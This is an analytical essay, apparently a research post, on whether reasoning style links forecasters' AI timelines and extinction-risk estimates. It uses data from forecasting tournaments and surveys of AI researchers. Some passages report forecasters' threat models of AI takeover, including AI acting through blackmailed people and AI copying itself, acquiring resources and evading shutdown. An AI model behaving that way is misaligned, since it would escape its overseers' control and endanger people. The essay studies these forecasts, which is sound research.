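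A new questionnaire would have to avoid words that bring different things to mind for different groups, a problem Stanovich and Toplak found in their own older items. Those items asked whether people should revise a "belief" when the evidence changes. They found that the word affected religious respondents differently, and they suspect that these people thought of God while secular people thought of something easier to give up. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between low open-mindedness and religious belief fell from 0.42 to 0.20. An item such as "A good argument can justify expecting something that has never happened" could have the same problem. If people who worry about AI thought of AI and agreed, the questionnaire would create the correlation it was meant to explain.

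### Four tests that could separate the explanations

| Test | Style is a common cause | Early dates raise risk | One belief about AI explains both | Selection explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure style on subjects other than AI | Style predicts both estimates | Style predicts risk only through timelines, if at all | Style predicts neither, unless it shaped the belief | Style predicts neither within a group |
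| Correlate the estimates within each group | Correlation remains if members differ in style | Correlation remains | Correlation remains if members differ in belief | Correlation disappears or reverses |
| Ask for the risk at a fixed arrival date | People with different styles still disagree | Most disagreement disappears | People with different beliefs still disagree | Groups may disagree, but style doesn't explain it |
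| Train people in one style | Both estimates move | Risk moves only if timelines do | Neither moves unless the belief does | Neither moves |

For the first test, researchers could give people forecasting problems in which an argument and the record of past cases point to different answers, and see which one they follow. The problems need a mix of good and bad outcomes, so that researchers don't mistake gloom for style. A gloomy person might expect AI early, because that sounds like bad news, and also expect it to be deadly. Heninger suspects that some people answer every question about a danger from a general feeling of doom. He proposes checking whether their answers correlate on questions that have no obvious connection, such as how far a warmer climate would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave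 higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which could come from gloom as easily as from style.

A test can separate reasoning style from pessimism by including both good and bad outcomes. If a new drug has a convincing mechanism but nine in ten similar drugs have failed, Ruth, who reasons from first principles, should be more hopeful than Martin, who relies on reference classes. If an engineer's model predicts that a dam will collapse but dams of that type rarely do, she should be more worried than he is. A pessimist would expect the worst in both cases. The test also needs several problems, because a single item with a reliability of 0.4 is too noisy to be much use. By the standard formula that Westfall and Yarkoni use, six comparable items together reach 0.8.

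To fix the arrival date, everyone could answer the same question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction within 30 years of AGI's arrival if it arrives in 2040. Counting from arrival gives every date the same period of danger. But Martin might infer from the early date that AI was easier to build than he had thought, and change his risk estimate as a result. The question could say that an international agreement had set the date, so that he could infer less about the technology from it. Asking about several dates would also show how much each person's risk estimate falls with more time to prepare.

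Training experiments would give the strongest evidence, because researchers can assign training at random. One group would practice finding reference classes, another building causal models, and a third would spend the same time on something unrelated. None of the exercises would mention AI. If both estimates changed in the two trained groups, style would have a causal effect on each, though part of its effect on risk might pass through timelines. The fixed-date question would help to separate that part. A short course might teach a technique without changing anyone's lasting preference, so finding no change in the estimates would be weak evidence against an effect of style.

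Such an experiment would need many participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side in the tournament, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The participants argued about the risks themselves and weren't trained in a different reasoning style, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that effects would be small. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one fifth of a standard deviation.

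The questions would also have to be worded the same way before and after training. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who gave the year by which AI would reach a stated probability had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave a probability for a stated year. A change of format could easily have a larger effect than the training. The same survey compared 49 people's answers to an identical question in 2016 and 2019, and found that their dates had moved later. A repeated survey like this could ask about risk as well. If a person's timeline and risk estimates changed together from year to year, a lasting style couldn't explain it, and the direct route or a changing belief about AI would be the more likely cause.

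No published study appears to measure reasoning style on other subjects and relate it to both timelines and risk estimates for AI. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) is only superficially similar. It combined a cognitive reflection test with a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, and found that the score didn't predict whether they believed an AI's predictions about their own behavior. Surveys of AI researchers have compared timelines with facts such as where people studied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also found that respondents who had thought more about the issue were more concerned, but it warns that concern may be what makes people think about it. Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts who know least about AI safety worry least, but they may know little because they aren't worried. Heninger checked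 a few pairs of answers from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by eye, including extinction risk and the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and saw no correlation. He suspected that the survey provided little information about AI safety researchers, the people he most wanted to test.

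## Do timelines and risk estimates go together across forecasters?

In several studies, researchers have asked the same people both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The answers give some idea of how strongly the two estimates are correlated.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, though the tables that Rose Hadshar published with the institute list 88 superforecasters. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and written reasons.

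The organizers paid forecasters for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons. They could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so for questions about years after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts, mainly because they were better at predicting one another. As Hadshar notes, they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may not mean they know more about the future.

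The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median answers. The last row comes from a survey after the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
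| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Year by which "advanced AI" is as likely as not | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI exists by 2070 | 13% | 20% |

The AI experts gave earlier dates and higher risks, as the hypothesis predicts. Their extinction estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Because the ratio shrinks at later dates, some of the disagreement is about when the danger will come. Over a short period, a risk estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's timeline, because dangerous AI would have to arrive within that period to cause extinction.

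Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 95% intervals for the median of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, so even the eightfold gap for 2100 is imprecise. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk put extinction from AI at 2%, and general existential-risk experts put it at 4.75%. The median date for advanced AI was 2046 for both the AI experts and the experts as a whole. Knowledge of AI therefore doesn't seem to explain why the experts and the superforecasters differed.

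Very small probabilities are also hard to compare. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower if the question included examples of unlikely events. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one of its employees guessed that this affected the tournament less, because the experts had already thought about the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But if superforecasters are more willing than experts to write down a tiny number, that habit explains some of the gap in risk estimates and wouldn't affect their timelines.

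Forecasters who gave low risk estimates could still consider AI important. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

### How far apart the dates were

The 14-year gap in the dates for advanced AI is small compared with each group's uncertainty. Hadshar reports ranges of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered the question, which defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews and quickly learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

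The survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although a smaller group of them had given a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. They therefore look moderately cautious or very skeptical, depending on whether their timeline comes from the tests or the labor question.

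The organizers also asked about *transformative AI*, which they defined as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the AI experts 15%, a fourfold difference, compared with 1.5-fold for AGI. That would fit Martin's reasoning, since he relies on the long record of slow growth and so doubts AI's economic effects more than its abilities. However, when the organizers asked separately in the same survey whether growth would reach that rate by 2100, the AI experts' median was 5%. This contradicts their first answer, because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. With 23 people answering quickly and without prizes, a fourfold difference could easily be noise.

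### Supposing that AGI arrives

The organizers of the same survey also asked people to estimate the risk of human extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. This is close to asking about a fixed arrival date, which could show whether timelines alone explain the difference in risk estimates.

| Median risk of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
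| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the tournament's results because it includes only people who also answered the survey. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI would arrive, and the experts' tripled.

Neither increase shows that people think AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early. If all the risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, a forecaster who gave that a 13% chance would have to multiply their risk estimate by almost eight on learning that it would happen, and one who gave it a 20% chance would have to multiply theirs by five. Both groups raised their estimates by less than this, presumably because they had also counted some danger from later AGI or from less capable AI.

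The experts' overall risk estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', because they thought AGI by 2070 was about 1.5 times as likely and extinction six times as likely if AGI came. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' timeline but kept their own view of the danger, their estimate would have been roughly 0.3%, still far below the experts' 2%. Earlier timelines were therefore not the main reason for the experts' higher estimate, since most of the gap remained when both groups assumed that AGI would come.

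The gap is much smaller for risk by 2200, where the experts' estimate is 2.3 times the superforecasters'. The experts added one percentage point for the extra century, while the superforecasters tripled their figure. If AGI arrived in 2055 and then carried the same small risk every year, a 1% risk by 2100 would become about 3% by 2200, which is what the superforecasters gave. The experts' answers imply that most of the danger comes within a few decades of AGI's arrival.

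A forecaster who treats AI like floods or wars would estimate a constant yearly risk, whereas one who follows the argument about losing control of AI would expect the danger to be concentrated near the start. This contrast suggests a difference in reasoning style and is the best sign of one in the tournament's numbers. But it comes from medians, and nobody asked these forecasters how they reached their estimates. They may also have imagined different arrival dates, since "by 2070" allows for 2035 as well as 2069.

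### Agreement about the next few years

The forecasters most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, which suggests that the worried ones did not simply expect faster progress at every stage. A reader who quoted this result in the discussion of the institute's announcement found it otherwise strange, but suggested that personality might explain it, because anxious people may have a strong prior that the world is dangerous.

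The agreement on short-run forecasts is some evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because a habit of reasoning that shapes people's dates for AGI should also have some effect on their forecasts for 2030. But forecasters can answer most short-run questions by extending recent trends a few years, which leaves little for argument or analogy to add. Ruth and Martin could both extend the same curve to 2030 and disagree about what happens afterwards. If this explanation is right, reasoning style affects only distant forecasts, which nobody can check soon.

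The teams' written summaries contain some direct evidence of how people reasoned. On one team, some members expected the test-passing system within a decade and others expected it much later. The team attributed the difference to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Those taking the long view pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked the obstacles, which is close to Martin's reasoning about dates. Those who expected the system sooner were extending a trend rather than reasoning from a mechanism as Ruth does.

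On risk, both sides argued from mechanisms. Forecasters with high estimates described AI systems that might build biological weapons, attack supply chains or use up resources that people need. Those with low estimates replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little for the effort of reaching them. The summaries don't show whether the same people doubted early dates because past predictions had failed and doubted extinction because some people live in remote places. If so, they based their timelines on a track record and their risk estimates on a causal argument, and a single reasoning style would not describe their thinking well.

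Karger and colleagues found that debate barely moved either group, but this is only weak evidence that the groups reason differently. People who reason differently might talk past each other, but participants gave simpler explanations for the failure to agree. One said that teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the question was no longer fresh. Another had wanted calls to examine the disagreements properly, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

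### If the groups' dates converged

The tournament recorded the two groups' views only once, in 2022. Tracking how the estimates change would be more informative. Suppose a later survey found that the superforecasters' dates now matched the experts'. If the superforecasters still gave a risk several times lower, a reasoning habit that pushes both estimates in the same direction could not explain the remaining difference between the groups. If their risk estimates had risen as their dates moved earlier, the cause would probably be the dates themselves or a changed belief about AI, since a lasting reasoning habit should not change in a few years.

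The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, but comparing its answers with the tournament's requires attention to the wording.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, not a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute rewrote its description of the result after a reader pointed out the difference.

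### When AI researchers moved their dates

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked many more people about both AI timelines and risk. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents are researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

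The survey's main milestone is *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also gave the probability that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, assuming such machines exist at some point.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
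| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of the milestone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast arrival date moved 13 years earlier. The median risk estimate stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. The risk question assumes that the machines will arrive eventually, so an earlier date can't raise the answer just by making arrival before a deadline more likely. It could raise it by leaving less time to prepare. Stephen McAleese's guess of about one percentage point of risk for each lost year would imply a 13-point increase, but neither the median nor the average rose.

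The common-cause explanation predicts that risk estimates stay stable when new evidence changes people's dates without changing how they reason. Risk estimates would also stay stable if they were unrelated to timelines. Another possibility is Cotra's view that opinions on risk follow how much people expect AI to speed up technology. The last row shows that researchers' expectations of a sudden speed-up were as steady as their risk estimates. Three unchanging medians can't establish a causal link, but they fit her account better than one in which dates drive risk.

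The surveys also have weaknesses. Different people answered each time, and in 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, although those from the original two gave similar answers. Only 15% of the people it contacted that year took part. Some AI researchers told Scientific American that they feared a bias toward alarm, and the magazine's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organizations that promote effective altruism. But only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists can't have made up much of the sample.

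Averages also can't show whether the individuals with the earliest dates gave the highest risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares groups and years in its main results, rather than each person's date with that person's risk estimate. Heninger checked the 2022 answers by eye and saw no correlation, which is some evidence that the link is weak among ordinary AI researchers. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone could calculate the correlation.

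The calculation would need care because the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers who gave a probability for a fixed year put the milestone 34 years away, while those who gave a year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away. When the survey asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. A single question is therefore a noisy measure of a person's timeline, and the noise would hide a real correlation. Comparing people who saw the same wording would remove some of that noise.

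### Differences among people who already worry

One survey reports the correlation across individual respondents. It covers 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who answered in February 2026 and agreed to share their responses. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates.

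About 6% of the variation in risk estimates goes with variation in dates (the square of the correlation). With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to just above zero. The sample also leaves out most of the range of opinion. Half the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045, so the sample included nobody like Martin. The correlation across the whole range could be much stronger.

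Selection alone could make the link between early timelines and high risk estimates vanish or reverse among members of the AI safety community. In this sample, early dates still went with higher risk estimates, but the data are also consistent with no link, so this is at most slight evidence against selection as the whole explanation.

Respondents' AGI timelines were more clearly related to their spending priorities than to their risk estimates. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing AI systems from seizing power, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may think the danger is just as great but less urgent.

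A forecaster can also estimate how the risk changes with the date AGI arrives. One forecaster on LessWrong put the overall risk from AI at about 50%, with 55% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 50% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060, and 45% if it arrives later. For this person, several extra decades of preparation lower the risk by about ten percentage points, which is far too little to turn an estimate like Ruth's into one like Martin's.

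### People who break the pattern

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in prediction contests, gives early dates and high risks. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, where AGI meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts. On a related question, the tournament's superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030. In a separate exercise, 13 Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first.

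Samotsvety's forecasts fit the correlation between dates and risk, but not the association between skill at general forecasting and low estimates. If the habits that make someone good at forecasting also led to late dates and low risks, this group should have agreed with the tournament's superforecasters. It may have differed because its members had spent longer on AI or knew more about it, and some may share a social circle with people who worry about it. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, but enough to show that being a good forecaster is a poor proxy for a reasoning style.

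Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, don't fit the correlation between shorter timelines and higher risk. At the end of October 2022, its users gave a 50% chance of a strong form of AGI by 2040, six years before the tournament experts' date for advanced AI. Yet they put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, below the AI experts' 3%, and a catastrophe at about 4%, a third of the experts' figure. The definitions differ slightly, and different users may have answered each question, so the mismatch between these crowd estimates may not reflect any one person's views.

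Some individuals do combine early timelines with relative optimism. One tournament team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an authority for early dates. He has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and expects it to extend people's lives and abilities, although he also writes about its dangers. Even in the 2026 survey of AI safety specialists, one respondent put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% while expecting AGI by 2045 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders came closer to the opposite view, combining a late date with real concern about the danger.

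## What did skeptics and concerned experts actually disagree about?

The 2022 tournament showed how far apart superforecasters and AI experts were on the danger from AI, but showed little about what would change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would persuade them.

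Eleven participants were skeptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The organizers began their search for this concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so both groups included good forecasters.

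The organizers chose people for their views on risk, so a large gap in risk estimates was expected. The groups' timelines are more informative because the organizers did not select for them. If one style of reasoning shapes both estimates, groups this far apart on risk should also be far apart on timelines.

### Eight weeks of argument

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be humanity's most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's risk estimate. The organizers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030. From about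 250 ideas, they chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour.

Everyone also estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median skeptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three were responding to the news and would probably have lowered their estimates without the project.

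Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written about itself. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The skeptics had learned the other side's points about AI but had perhaps missed its starting assumption that things go badly by default.

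The definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap either. A skeptic might think that AI could kill billions of people but not everyone. However, when the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were closer but still very far apart, at 1% for skeptics and 32% for concerned experts.

### Three different timelines

The participants dated three developments, and the groups agreed about only one of them.

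| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

Powerful AI again means AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of such AI, as with Ruth and Martin, gives a risk after arrival of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the skeptics' both before and after the division, so the groups' timelines for powerful AI explain none of the gap.

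Despite this agreement, the two groups may well have expected powerful AI at different times. Someone who expects it around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2085 could both give it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but the second person would expect 50 more years in which to make it safe. Still, a skeptic who expects AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work this century takes the technology more seriously than the many superforecasters in the tournament who, by McCluskey's account, dismissed it as hype.

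The third row concerns a much higher level of AI. Participants gave the year, if any, by which AI would have at least as large a power advantage over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The two groups' medians were 405 years apart, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". This disagreement about timing could explain much of the gap in risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI this powerful, and a skeptic gives such AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2100 while a concerned participant gives it 75%. Their estimates of the risk if it arrives by then would be 2.4% and 27%, which differ by a factor of 11 instead of 170.

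However, this date is already partly a risk estimate. Someone who thinks AI will have that much power by 2045 expects humans to lose control of the future within a few decades, and needs only to add that AI will use its power badly to reach a high risk estimate. The two estimates are not the same, because, as some participants pointed out, the change could be good. But the wording of the question guarantees some correlation between them, whatever causes people to hold either view.

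The question about economic growth is a better test because it doesn't involve power or control. The lowest probability in the concerned group was 15%, above the skeptics' highest of 11.2%. The organizers also asked for the risk of catastrophe if the growth happened. The median skeptic gave 0.5%, five times their unconditional estimate, while the median concerned participant gave 26%, close to their unconditional one. When both groups assumed this growth, the gap between them narrowed from a factor of about 200 to a factor of 52, so timelines explain only part of the disagreement.

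Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Six of those eight were among the 11 concerned participants. One of the six, whom the organizers call Stella (all the participants' names are aliases), reasoned that if AI could produce growth of 15% a year, people must have found a way to control it. Stella therefore associates earlier transformation with lower risk, the reverse of the usual pattern.

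The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Self-driving cars had shown how long the last few difficult tasks can take. Robots would probably lag behind software. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this outcome a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that AI could act through computer networks or through people it had paid or blackmailed, and that AI as capable as humans would quickly speed up the research needed to surpass them.

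Ajeya Cotra considers this last disagreement decisive, and it concerns a belief about AI. But several skeptics defended their side with track records. Blake observed that people have often predicted that a new technology would kill an old one, and that the old one usually persisted. Ash said that people take longer than expected to adopt anything completely new. If the skeptics drew their belief about the pace of AI from such records, reasoning style could have contributed to the disagreement.

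### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half of humanity, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period in which AI first causes one of these outcomes | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
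| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30% because they are separate medians, which need not sum to the total. The groups nearly agree on the danger over the whole period, but the concerned participants put almost all of it before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over centuries.

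Part of the agreement comes from including milder harms. The groups gave similar estimates for a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI before 2100, and the skeptics' median (4%) was higher than the concerned group's (2%). They differed much more on extinction. The concerned group's estimate was 17 times the skeptics' for extinction through human misuse of AI (0.5% against 0.03%), 300 times for extinction caused accidentally by AI (3% against 0.01%), and 600 times for extinction caused intentionally by AI (12% against 0.02%).

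A prior against strange conclusions would produce this pattern. People have misused every powerful technology, so harm from misuse is easy to believe, whereas a machine choosing to exterminate people has no precedent. But someone who expects AI systems to remain tools, with no goals of their own, would give the same answers without distrusting strange conclusions in general. The skeptics often argued that AI might stay tool-like, so this explanation is at least as plausible.

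The thousand-year answers also suggest that the skeptics' low risk estimates depend on the question's 2100 deadline. James, a skeptic, said in a call with Stella that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He accepted that people could build such an AI, that it could become misaligned and that it could try to kill everyone, but he thought each step would take a long time. A belief that large changes take a long time leads to both late dates and a low risk by 2100. This belief is the project's best candidate for a common cause of the two estimates, though it could be either a conclusion from the history of technology or a specific belief about AI.

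### Measuring a crux

To compare cruxes, the organizers measured each one's *value of information*, which is how much a person expects learning the answer to change their estimate. Their example is an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk from AI at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%.

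Write p for her present estimate and p′ for her estimate after learning the answer. The size of the change is

p′ × log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The logarithms make a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% count as substantial, which matters because half the participants start near zero. The organizers then divided the result by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scored 2.08% of that maximum, about as high as the concerned group's better cruxes.

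These are some of the events the participants considered, all with deadlines around 2030. Before considering any of them, the skeptics had a median risk estimate of 0.10% and the concerned experts had one of 25%.

| Event | Chance it happens (skeptics / concerned) | Skeptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% | 25% |
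| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| AI suddenly needs 100 times less computation for the same result | 2% / 15% | 0.30% | 32% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% / 12% | 0.05% | 10% |

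Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

The row on computation helps test the idea that a single belief about AI explains the disagreement. Participants on both sides took such a jump within a single month as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. If the groups differed mainly over whether AI would speed up its own development, they should nearly agree once they suppose that it has. But the concerned group's estimate would still be more than 100 times the skeptics'. The result was similar when they supposed that an AI had, without being asked, written and deployed software that was better at writing AI, with medians of 0.21% for the skeptics and 30% for the concerned group. These answers count against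 the simplest version of the single-belief explanation, but they don't rule it out, because participants may have pictured a mild case or an extreme one depending on what they already believed.

### Blake and Yael

A crux can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. *Value of discrimination* measures how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the crux's answer. The organizers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

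The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways of copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating in the outside world. The organizers illustrated how this crux works with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, because the question would reduce the pair's disagreement by the median amount.

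Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will report the finding, and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. If they do, Blake's risk estimate will rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they don't, Blake's estimate will fall to 0.196% and Yael's to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

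To average these two outcomes, the organizers needed one probability for the pair. They converted each person's probability into odds and took the geometric mean, which gives 22.17%. Weighting the two gaps by this figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point, or 4.6%. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 5.35%, because the organizers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. If p and q are the two people's estimates, the measure that gives their result is

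(p − q) × (log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)))

This is the sum of how much each person would improve their logarithmic accuracy score by switching to the other's estimate if the other is right.

Blake's estimate hardly changes in either case. The pair is likely to converge only because Yael will worry less if evaluators have found nothing by 2030. The same was true of the groups. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators did find something, but the median skeptic gave that only a 1% chance. Even so, this question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 pairs.

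Several things other than a disagreement about how to reason could explain why the participants found no better crux than this. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time until 2100, and the participants considered each event alone, although several surprises together could change their estimates much more. The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since that alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1%.

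For this reason, Rosenberg and colleagues also compared the value of each person's most valuable question with the maximum possible for that person. The median was 9.5% of that maximum for the skeptics and 5.3% for the concerned group. By this measure, the skeptics were at least as willing as the concerned group to learn from events in the next few years.

### What counted as good evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that many of the arguments weren't really about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics, it was that AI would kill everyone, when humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. For the concerned group, it was that humanity would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent.

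Some skeptics gave reasons that would apply to any subject. Blake told a concerned participant, Wesley, that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. Gus had become very suspicious of thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. These are the project's clearest signs of reasoning style because they express a general, lasting distrust of one kind of evidence.

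Wesley, by contrast, considered reference classes "less appropriate in this domain", where they were less useful than usual, and therefore argued about AI directly. This judgment was specific to AI, and Wesley apparently uses reference classes elsewhere. If most concerned participants reason like Wesley, they have no general preference for first principles. They have concluded that the usual method fails for AI, so their view of AI would explain how they reason about it.

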